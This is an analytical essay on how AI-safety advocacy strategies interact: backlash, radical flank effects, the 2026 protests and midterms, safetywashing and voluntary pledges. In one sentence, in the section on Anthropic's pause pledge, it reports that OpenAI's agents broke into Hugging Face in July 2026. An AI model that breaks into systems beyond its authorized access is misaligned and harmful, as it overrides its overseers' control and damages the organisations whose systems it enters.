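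The term also depends on the scale used to measure value. If A and B are independent, both fail 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. If value is measured as the negative logarithm of the chance of failure, the two contributions add exactly and the interaction is zero. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, call supermodularity "a cardinal concept", meaning that it depends on the sizes of differences in value as well as on which outcome is better. They cite a patent race model in which the firms' payoffs are supermodular only after taking logarithms.

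Net harm does not have this problem, since 37% is worse than 40% on any scale that ranks a higher chance of success as better. A risk-neutral funder also has a reason to use plain probabilities. If success is worth the same however it comes about, expected impact rises in proportion to the probability of success, so the 12 points of overlap are a reason to pay less for the second strategy.

### Who harms whom

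The formula for I gives the same number if A and B trade places, so the interaction term can't be used to determine which strategy harms the other. Suppose A cuts B's chance from 40% to 20%, so that the pair has a 44% chance and the term is −0.26. The term would also be −0.26 if A did nothing to B but B cut A's chance from 30% to about 7%. To reduce the harm, a funder would have to change how A operates in the first case and how B operates in the second.

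Pharmacologists have met this problem too. In *A general pharmacodynamic interaction model identifies perpetrators and victims in drug interactions*, Wicha, Chen and colleagues (2017) analysed 200 combination experiments in yeast. In 67% of them, one drug (the "perpetrator") changed the effect of the other (the "victim") but not vice versa. In 11%, each drug changed the other's effect, and in 22% there was no interaction. Conventional methods could not classify the one-way cases, so Wicha and colleagues estimated a separate effect in each direction. Their results show that a symmetric measure can miss the direction of many interactions, although yeast experiments can't establish how often political strategies affect each other in only one direction.

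Benaija and Kjiri (2015), in *Project portfolio selection*, suggest estimating the factor by which a new project would multiply the cost and completion time of each project already under way. Managers can keep track of direction between two strategies in a similar way, by recording the causal influence of each on the other. In the example with interference, the influence is −30 points from A to B and zero from B to A.

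### Effects that need three strategies

Measuring every pair of strategies can still miss a serious problem that appears only when three run together. Suppose three campaigns each back a different AI bill, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. Legislators have time to consider two bills properly, so any two campaigns can run without interfering with each other, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. With three bills, legislators give each less attention, and every campaign's chance falls to 10%. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, so adding the third campaign lowers it by nine percentage points.

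Someone who had tested each campaign alone and in pairs would not expect this. The three single values add up to 60%, and each pair has an interaction term of −4 points from overlap, which gives a forecast of 48%. The shortfall of 21 points is the three-way interaction:

V(ABC) − V(AB) − V(AC) − V(BC) + V(A) + V(B) + V(C) − V(none)

A third activity can also make two others complements. In an example from Porter and Siggelkow, a clothing chain gains more from daily deliveries when its shops also order daily, but only if it has a system that tracks sales as they happen.

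The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of strategies. Ten strategies form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. Leaving out the empty set and the ten sets with a single strategy gives 1,013 possible interactions, of which only 45 are between pairs.

Milgrom and Roberts say that one can check for complements pair by pair, holding everything else fixed, but the check has to succeed for every setting of everything else. Ten strategies form 45 pairs, and for each pair the other eight strategies can be on or off in 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which makes 11,520 checks. Nobody could run them all, so an analyst has to judge which groups of strategies plausibly compete for the same legislators, staff or public attention.

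Researchers who explain model predictions often condense the backgrounds into one number per pair, which can be misleading. The Shapley interaction index, for example, is a weighted average of a pair's interaction term over all backgrounds. For any two of the three campaigns, the term is −4 points without the third and −25 points with it, so the index is −14, which is not close to either value. *Faith-Shap* and other work propose different indices. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes one that adds the effects of larger groups to the pair terms when the analysis stops at pairs. For the three bills, this index would make every pair of campaigns look more harmful than it is, and a funder might cancel two campaigns when cancelling one would be enough.

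## Backlash: when one campaign changes the audience for another

Backlash is opposition that one strategy provokes and that also hurts another. Suppose activists block the entrance of an AI laboratory in the same month that a policy institute asks senators to pass a bill requiring safety tests. If senators and voters see the two groups as one movement, the blockade can change the bill's chances, even if the groups have never spoken to each other. Sociologists have argued for decades about whether such actions raise or lower those chances.

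### From a protest to a vote

For the blockade to hurt the bill, people have to hear about it and connect it with the whole movement, not just the activists who carried it out. They then have to think worse of the policy institute, and their change of mind has to reach someone with a vote. The effect shrinks at each step. If 60% of voters hear about the blockade, half of those connect it with the institute, and a fifth of that half turn against the institute's bill, the bill loses 6% of voters.

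The blockade may also make people think better of the institute. A movement's radical flank is the faction with the most extreme demands or tactics, and one theory holds that it makes the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. A rival theory predicts assimilation, in which dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone on the same side. The blockade would help the bill if it produced contrast and hurt the bill if it produced assimilation.

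### What researchers have measured

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to the American civil rights movement. He measured "exogenous income", which a review of his later book in Southern Changes (1990) explains as financial support from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. According to a summary by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, Haines argued in a 1984 article that the more radical black organisations caused white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and that the "white backlash" many people believed in did not happen.

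Donating costs money, so it is a more convincing sign of support than an answer in a survey. But the timing of donations can't show what caused them. A radical group may turn to harsher tactics because a moderate rival is already winning public attention, in which case the moderates' success comes first. Growing concern about civil rights could also have produced both militancy and donations.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of activists. It reports one experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people and another on climate change with 1,656, all recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone in an experiment read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group whose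 demands and tactics were each either moderate or radical. Moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. The radical animal rights activists blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat lorries and in some cases advocated violence, and the radical climate activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

The moderate group received these average ratings, on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment and a 100-point scale in the climate one:

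| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights, other group moderate | Animal rights, other group radical | Climate, other group moderate | Climate, other group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

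"Other group radical" refers here to tactics. Radical demands affected only identification with the moderates, and only in the animal rights experiment. Radical tactics increased support for the moderates by only about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. In the animal rights experiment, they also lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained.

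These results support contrast, but the study's design also made contrast more likely. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that a longer gap might have produced more assimilation. The study also always compared a radical second group with a moderate one, never with no second group. The results are therefore more useful to a funder deciding which tactics a second group should use than to one deciding whether to fund a second group at all.

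Social Change Lab looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the ten days after. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group. Each extra point of awareness was associated with an extra 0.14 points of identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points of support for it. The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

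But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. Multiplying that by the two coefficients gives 0.03 points of identification and 0.02 of support, about a third of the rises the survey recorded. Something else must account for the rest, possibly the COP27 climate summit, which was under way at the time. Social Change Lab replied that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. If the summit were behind the pattern, one would expect an association with both. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because someone who followed the news more closely that fortnight could have heard more about both groups and warmed to the familiar charity without changing their mind about policy. The survey also put the two groups side by side, as the experiments did.

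### What decides the sign

Whether a radical flank helps or hurts moderates seems to depend largely on whether people can tell the two apart. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Participants then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe a historical parallel in the Texas women's movement, where McCammon, Bergner and Arch found that moderates gained access to political elites by publicly separating themselves from radicals.

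Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit of radical tactics to shrink, and perhaps turn into harm, if a movement's opponents persuade the public that its factions are really one group. Their climate experiment contained a hint of this. Part of the benefit came from participants' belief that other people supported the moderates, and when the analysis accounted for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

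The effect of a radical flank also depends on the audience. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about movements that were wholly nonviolent, wholly violent or mixed. In the experiment on a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants), a violent flank increased support for the moderates. In the experiment on an American campaign against fracking (455 participants), it instead reduced support for the radicals. People in the American experiment who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. A flank could therefore affect a movement's sympathisers but have a different effect, or none, on the undecided legislators the movement needs.

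Chenoweth and Schock studied whether armed challenges affect the outcomes of mass nonviolent campaigns happening at the same time. Simpson and colleagues cite them as finding no evidence of an effect either way. An average effect near zero could mean that armed challenges rarely matter, or that they help some campaigns about as much as they hurt others.

### Support for a group and the odds of a law

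None of the gains in the experiments or the British survey extended to policy. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics did not change participants' views on climate policy or eating less meat. In the British survey, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen more became slightly less favourable to climate policies, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The survey also showed signs of polarisation. Among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more, while among people who did not identify with Friends of the Earth, they tended to support them less. This pattern was clear when Social Change Lab compared overall levels of awareness, but not when it compared changes over the two weeks.

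A real gain in support for a policy may not change the odds that it becomes law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster. If 45 senators favour an AI bill, a campaign that wins over ten more still falls short. If 58 favour it, winning over two more is enough to pass it, and offending two who were about to agree is enough to block it. A survey of public opinion doesn't show which situation a bill is in.

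A protest can also help a law pass by drawing attention to an issue, even if it makes no one more popular. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked its tactics, and the group declared that it had failed. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the protests with drawing so much attention to insulation that more moderate groups gained ground and policy changed. This is one case, and the researchers chose it already knowing how it ended, but it is a reason not to assume that protests can change laws only by winning over the public.

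### Leicht's case against an AI safety movement

People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about whether to seek mass support at all. In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued that the attempt would probably do more harm than good. Part of his argument is that a movement would fail at its own aims:

- Arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to mobilise many people. Organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology in general.
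- Useful policy changes as the technology does. A movement built around a limit of 10²⁵ operations for training a model would by now be defending an unworkable rule. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but members of a movement may feel betrayed.
- Nobody can see the risk from AI fall. Road safety campaigners can point to deaths when they move from seat belts to speed limits, and AI safety campaigners have no such measure.

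Leicht therefore expects the movement to stick to outdated demands or drift towards more popular causes, while politicians satisfy it with rules that do little for safety. So far, this is mainly a reason to expect little from the movement itself.

Leicht also argues that AI safety already has genuine public support, and that organising this support would interfere with it by making it look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which he credits to their belief that the opposition was really grassroots. In his example, legislators don't care much about the votes of 5,000 campaigners, but see the campaigners as a sign of a wider public mood. If legislators learned that wealthy funders had recruited the campaigners, they would no longer see them that way, and might also dismiss support that had arisen without any funder's help.

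Leicht also expects guilt by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so protests would shape their view of the whole field, and opponents would blame policy experts for the protesters' mistakes. Shared funders would make that charge easier to believe. He knows the research on radical flanks and accepts that activists can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that funders who deliberately build a movement could keep it distinct from their other grantees. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a single constituency, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for legislation on child sexual abuse material.

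Several movement builders gave Transformer their side. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced systems, described it as a big tent whose members may have different worries but must agree on its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers, co-author of a Social Change Lab report on AI movements, thought experts underestimate how well the public can follow complex subjects. She credited the climate movement's success to groups that shared one goal but used very different tactics, and was unsure whether the AI groups could agree on a goal. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK cited the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying with popular support. That campaign took two decades to end the slave trade and about three more to end slavery, which would be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

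The movement builders' best argument may be that expert advocacy has less to lose than Leicht assumes. The experts' successes have been fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Suppose one success is enough, the two strategies succeed independently, and the movement has a 5% chance of success. By the break-even rule, if the experts have a 40% chance without the movement, it does net harm once it lowers their chance by a little over three percentage points. If they have only a 10% chance, it does net harm only once it cuts that chance almost in half. Leicht and his critics therefore disagree about how promising each strategy is on its own, as well as about whether officials will tell the groups apart.

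### The attack, the marches and the hunger strikes of 2026

In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and tried to break into the company's headquarters with a chair. Duffy reported for CNN, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that the man had posted in PauseAI's online chat, which anyone can join. He had also asked on the forum of Stop AI, another group, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said it told him yes and that he then stopped posting. Both groups disavowed the attack. PauseAI said he was not a formal member, and Stop AI said it had removed its co-founders the year before over "provocative statements regarding violence".

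The first reactions fit both theories. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing it has consequences. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at the company, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he took a milder view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. The sociologist Doug McAdam thought that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned its fringe. PauseAI and Stop AI disowned the attack, which is what helped the moderates in the Austrian experiment, but people will forget a firebomb less easily than the vandalism typical of climate radicals. These reactions come from a few people with a stake or a theory, and they don't show whether any senator became less willing to meet a policy expert.

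Marches continued after the attack, but the reported crowds did not grow. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported that nearly 200 people had marched on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI one weekend in March. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens at a similar march on 17 September. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported about 30 protesters in New York and about three times as many in San Francisco on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The later protests took place on Thursdays, when most people work, so the smaller numbers shouldn't be blamed on the attack.

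The November protests are more useful for testing Leicht's prediction of drift. Elbadil reported that protesters in New York also carried banners demanding an end to wars and to the US immigration enforcement agency, and raised surveillance cameras and the environment. This resembles the mixture of causes Leicht expected. In San Francisco, Africanews' *US* (2026) reported, protesters kept to one subject and carried signs reading "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human intervention). The marchers in September had asked for a general pause and a treaty, so some organisers evidently can change their demands within weeks. But crowds this small consist mostly of committed people, and Leicht was writing about mass movements.

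Hunger strikers have aimed at the companies more than at the public. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and Michaël Trazzi held a shorter one outside Google DeepMind in London. The strikes got wide press coverage but no response from either company (Morgan 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). Elliot Callender, 22, began another outside Anthropic in November 2026. He wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement and spend its money lobbying for a treaty between two countries. In Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he says a strike of more than 40 days would be "bad press" for the company. He was on his tenth day when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described the gap between the movement's urgent warnings and its caution about drastic measures.

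### The midterm elections

Many candidates who favoured strict AI rules won in the congressional elections of November 2026, which suggests that protests and violence had not badly discredited the cause. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report, lists the results for Public First, a political funding group that supports stricter regulation and is backed in part by Anthropic. The group says it spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of far-reaching AI laws in California and Colorado. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

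This counts against the most pessimistic forecasts of backlash, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects. Voters across the country were turning against Republicans. Many were angry about data centres, the large, power-hungry buildings that house AI systems, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. A series of AI-enabled cyberattacks had added to the alarm. With concern this widespread, the protests could have lost Public First's candidates some votes without anyone noticing. To find out, one would need to compare similar districts with and without protests, or surveys from before and after the April attack.

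The election results also can't show whether movement building hurts expert advocacy. Leicht worried about what officials think of experts, which votes for candidates don't measure. Public First spends donors' money on advertising, a different strategy from mass protest. Its success is compatible with his view that AI safety already had enough public support.

### Leading the Future and the backlash against the industry

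The clearest sign of backlash in 2026 came from an opposing group, Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group supports candidates who favour light regulation and opposes those who do not. Its main backers are the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) reported receipts of $25.2 million, spending of $13.4 million and $51.1 million in cash on 31 March.

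Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who was running in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed by the network's Democratic arm, shows $1.2 million spent on the race by mid-February. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker built on official filings, puts the total spent against him at $8.16 million. Bores lost in June, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. In his concession speech, reported by WYSU (2026), he said that the industry's donors had tried to frighten people and had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back".

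NDTV Profit's account of the following months supports him. Bores's defeat mobilised AI safety advocates. Brockman, who had already given $25 million that year, dropped a plan to give the same again after heavy criticism from OpenAI employees. The cancelled gift was three times what Think Big had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, reported for Politico that a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, had launched in June specifically to counter groups like Leading the Future. The campaign against Bores achieved its aim but seems to have made the network's other campaigns harder.

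Some of the hostility came from the network's natural allies. The White House was displeased that Leading the Future gives to both parties, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. A separate group loyal to President Trump then announced a $100 million campaign, but nearly three months later it had little visible spending.

In the general election, the network mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its record of 41 winners out of 48, with two races still undecided, is weak evidence of its influence. Its largest late gamble was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Miller and colleagues put the spending on her at $4.8 million, through two committees. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributes $2.51 million in spending on her to one of them, Building the Future. Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, but Republicans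 were losing in many places, and nobody can tell how she would have done without the money.

A shortage of funds does not explain the caution. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to its affiliates. Critics saw the retreat as proof that the industry's support had become a liability. But Miller and colleagues note that Public First, which was on the popular side of the issue, also withdrew from most general election contests. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the network's explanation is that money does more in primaries, where it can make a little-known candidate familiar. A Republican primary in Montana, described in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), offers some support for this. A candidate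 there lost by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

The backlash may also matter less in Congress than it did in the campaign. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents need only 41 senators to block a bill, and they can look for them in states where AI was never an issue.

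## Legitimization: when one strategy gives cover to what another opposes

Legitimization happens when one strategy gives credibility or reassurance to an actor or practice that another strategy is trying to change. It can weaken the second strategy without offending anyone. For example, respected safety researchers might agree to test an AI company's models before release. The tests may find real faults, but if officials conclude from the arrangement that the company has its risks under control, they will be less inclined to listen to a campaign to halt its work.

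Legitimization can work in three ways. People may trust a company more because of who works with it. They may feel that someone is dealing with the problem and stop asking for stronger measures. Or the company may adopt voluntary rules that take away the reason to pass a law. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Credibility lent to a company

An official who can't judge an AI company's precautions may judge the company by the people it attracts. Suppose the official thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that respected safety researchers would agree to work with a careful company 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. If they agree, the official should raise the probability that the company is careful from 50% to 67%.

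That inference is sound only if the researchers are that selective. If they would work with either kind of company 80% of the time, perhaps because both have models worth studying, their agreement is no evidence, and the official should stay at 50% instead of going up 17 points. Safety work can then, without anyone intending it, give AI development a reputation for safety that the work doesn't justify. Critics call this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

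The company's credibility damages a campaign against AI development only if the official goes from trusting the company to trusting its plan to keep building, and then comes to see a demand to stop as unreasonable. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, complained that responsible scaling policies had this effect. In such a policy, a company says what precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used these policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, a research group that promoted the policies, had presented its own version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. People whom Leahy and Gabe tried to persuade had often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

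The campaigners were describing their own meetings, but they could not know how those meetings would have gone without the policies. Commenters also disputed their charge that people who privately wanted a stop were lying when they promoted something milder. One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. Another suspected that many people in the field did not want a stop. If so, the field really was divided, as officials had heard, and the campaign lost support because of that disagreement.

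### Reassurance that lowers demand for stronger measures

The strongest evidence for reassurance comes from climate policy. Behavioural scientists ran six experiments, most of which asked people whether they would introduce a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. This second group could adopt both policies.

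| Participants | Nudge | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support for the tax with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, same design | Green energy | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, told more about the tax's costs | Green energy | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, told more about the tax's costs | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, told more about the tax's costs | Retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
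| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Green energy | 76% | 59% |

The last row compares people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the nudge first, and everyone in it decided on both policies. The drops in the second and third rows are not statistically significant, but across all the environmental experiments support fell by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so the weaker measure had to address the same problem to reduce support, and participants weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

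The damage was also easy to prevent. In the final experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when they decided on it first, and 60% did when they decided on the nudge first. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72%, and the nudge stayed about as popular as before. All these choices were hypothetical, so the experiments can't show how much a drop in survey support would affect a vote in a legislature.

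Researchers have looked for the same effect in geoengineering, which covers proposals to cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, or to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Many scientists worry that people who hear of these techniques will care less about cutting emissions. Some early experiments supported this worry. In a survey of 984 Americans, reading about certain ways of removing carbon dioxide made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for cutting emissions. The same team later ran two more experiments and found very small effects or none, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022).

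*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports a stricter test. 2,284 Americans read texts on several topics, a mix meant to hide the study's purpose. One group read about climate change and solar geoengineering, another about climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third read nothing about the climate. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence they had earned in the study. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the other two. Average support for a carbon tax, on a five-point scale, was 3.71 in the geoengineering group and about 3.8 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

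A study that is too small can miss an effect, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For the carbon tax, they could rule out effects larger than 0.21 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. That is half the average drop in the nudge experiments, so they would have detected an effect as large as the nudge's.

Studies with other designs found similar results. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people and found little effect unless the message was extreme. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, groups of players could spend money to avert a shared disaster, and on average they spent more on prevention when geoengineering was also available.

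One likely reason that a nudge reassures people when geoengineering does not is that the nudge sounds painless and effective. On average, participants thought it would do about as much good as the tax. A plan to spray particles into the stratosphere sounds like a last resort, and Americans became more concerned about global warming when researchers gave them a balanced account of it in 2024. Some of the experiments that did find a drop in support for cutting emissions described geoengineering in very optimistic terms. If AI works the same way, a company that presents a testing partnership as proof that its models are safe will do more damage to a campaign for regulation than one whose testers publish what they could not check.

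Reassurance can also make the people who run a dangerous system less careful. Besides social shirking, Sagan's argument about nuclear guards included overcompensation, in which managers who trust the extra protection take larger risks. He also warned of common-mode errors, where an added guard defeats the protection that the others provide, for instance by helping thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of being willing to do that, the chance that at least one is willing rises from 9.6% with ten guards to 18.2% with twenty. Similarly, at an AI company with outside testers, staff might check less, managers might release a more capable model sooner, and a tester with access to the model might leak it. How often such failures occur at AI companies is unknown.

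### Voluntary rules that forestall law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to keep a law from passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a contest between polluting firms and the consumers who suffer from the pollution. Consumers can push for a law, but organising is costly. The firms move first, and if they voluntarily cut pollution enough, what consumers would still gain from a law is no longer worth the cost of organising.

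In an invented example, a law would be worth 100 to campaigners, and a campaign would cost them 40 and succeed 80% of the time. Without voluntary measures, their expected net gain from campaigning is 0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40. If the firms offer voluntary measures worth v, a law would add only 100 − v, so campaigning is worthwhile only if 0.8 × (100 − v) is more than 40. The firms can therefore stop the campaign by offering measures worth 50.

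The chance of a law falls from 80% to zero, which is complete interference, yet the campaigners are better off with a certain 50 than an expected 40. The firms gain too. If each unit of protection costs them as much as it is worth to the campaigners, they pay 50 instead of an expected 80. Maxwell and his colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, once the costs of political influence are included. They also found that American firms cut toxic emissions more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. This is good evidence that the threat of a law produces voluntary measures, but weaker evidence that those measures then prevent the law.

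The good result depends on the firms keeping their commitments. A written pledge is less reliable than a filter fitted to a chimney, which tends to stay there, because a company can withdraw a pledge in an afternoon. Suppose the campaigners disband after accepting the voluntary measures, and the firms then abandon them. If a new campaign would cost 90 and bring an expected 80, nobody starts one, and the campaigners end up with nothing. The bargain is also worse if the danger comes from an entire industry, because one company's voluntary rules do not bind its competitors.

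### Working with a careful developer or stopping them all

People who fear advanced AI have long disagreed about whether to help the companies that build it. One group wants to support whichever developer seems more careful than the others, by joining its staff, testing its models or advising it. They expect someone to build very powerful AI whatever campaigners do, and would prefer the leader to be a company that takes the danger seriously. They also argue that a safety method is useless unless developers adopt it and have staff who understand it well enough to apply it.

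Their opponents want to stop all developers. In their view, no company is on course to make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) safe, so a careful company that keeps up with careless ones would cause the same disaster, and it can't slow down alone without losing its investors. They add that much safety research makes models more useful, which speeds up development. They believe governments might agree to a stop if they understood the danger, and that cheerful safety researchers at the companies make this harder. Support for a stop is broader than it once was. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that over 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

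Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a stop is. Suppose that one success is enough, that the two strategies succeed independently, and that working with a careful developer has a 20% chance of success, which a talented researcher raises to 20.01% by joining the company. If the campaign for a stop has a 10% chance, the researcher adds 0.009 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and the move does net harm only if it lowers the campaign's chance by more than about 0.011 points. If the campaign has an 80% chance, the researcher adds only 0.002 points, and lowering the campaign's chance by 0.0025 points cancels the gain. Two people could therefore agree on how much good the researcher would do at the company, and on how much cover the move would give the company, and still disagree about whether the researcher should take the job.

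### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic is the usual example of a comparatively careful developer. Its responsible scaling policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

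The people who wanted to stop all developers had warned that competition would defeat voluntary restraint, and here it did. But they had also claimed that such policies displaced stronger rules, and the pledge's removal is not evidence of that. Establishing it would require finding a bill that lost support while the pledge was in force because legislators thought the pledge made it unnecessary. If that happened, committee records and lobbying letters may contain traces, and support for binding rules should have increased more after February among legislators who had cited the pledge than among those who never mentioned it.

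In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That alone could have changed many minds, so a general rise in demand for regulation that year would not be enough to show that something else had caused it. Company policies may also have made legislation easier by giving legislators something to copy. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several had already been doing voluntarily.

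### Warnings from inside the laboratories

Working at a laboratory can also give a person the standing to criticise it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the 1,134 signatories at launch included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. "The names are the story," the outlet wrote. Fortune (2026) found the statement striking because the signatories' employers normally compete fiercely and face enormous commercial pressure.

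The open letter from frontier lab employees offered evidence that the people building these systems are worried about them, which the same letter from an outside group could not have done. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But by one count quoted in that post, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, although they included many senior people.

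Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement understated the danger. For example, he objected that the phrase "develop security measures" makes the problem sound solvable by ordinary methods. On his reading, a warning can be reassuring. thezvi shared some of his regret but thought plainer language would have attracted fewer signatures. Losing signatures would have weakened the statement, since its force came from who signed it. But an official who hears that even the laboratories want only preparation may well find a call for an immediate stop more extreme than before.

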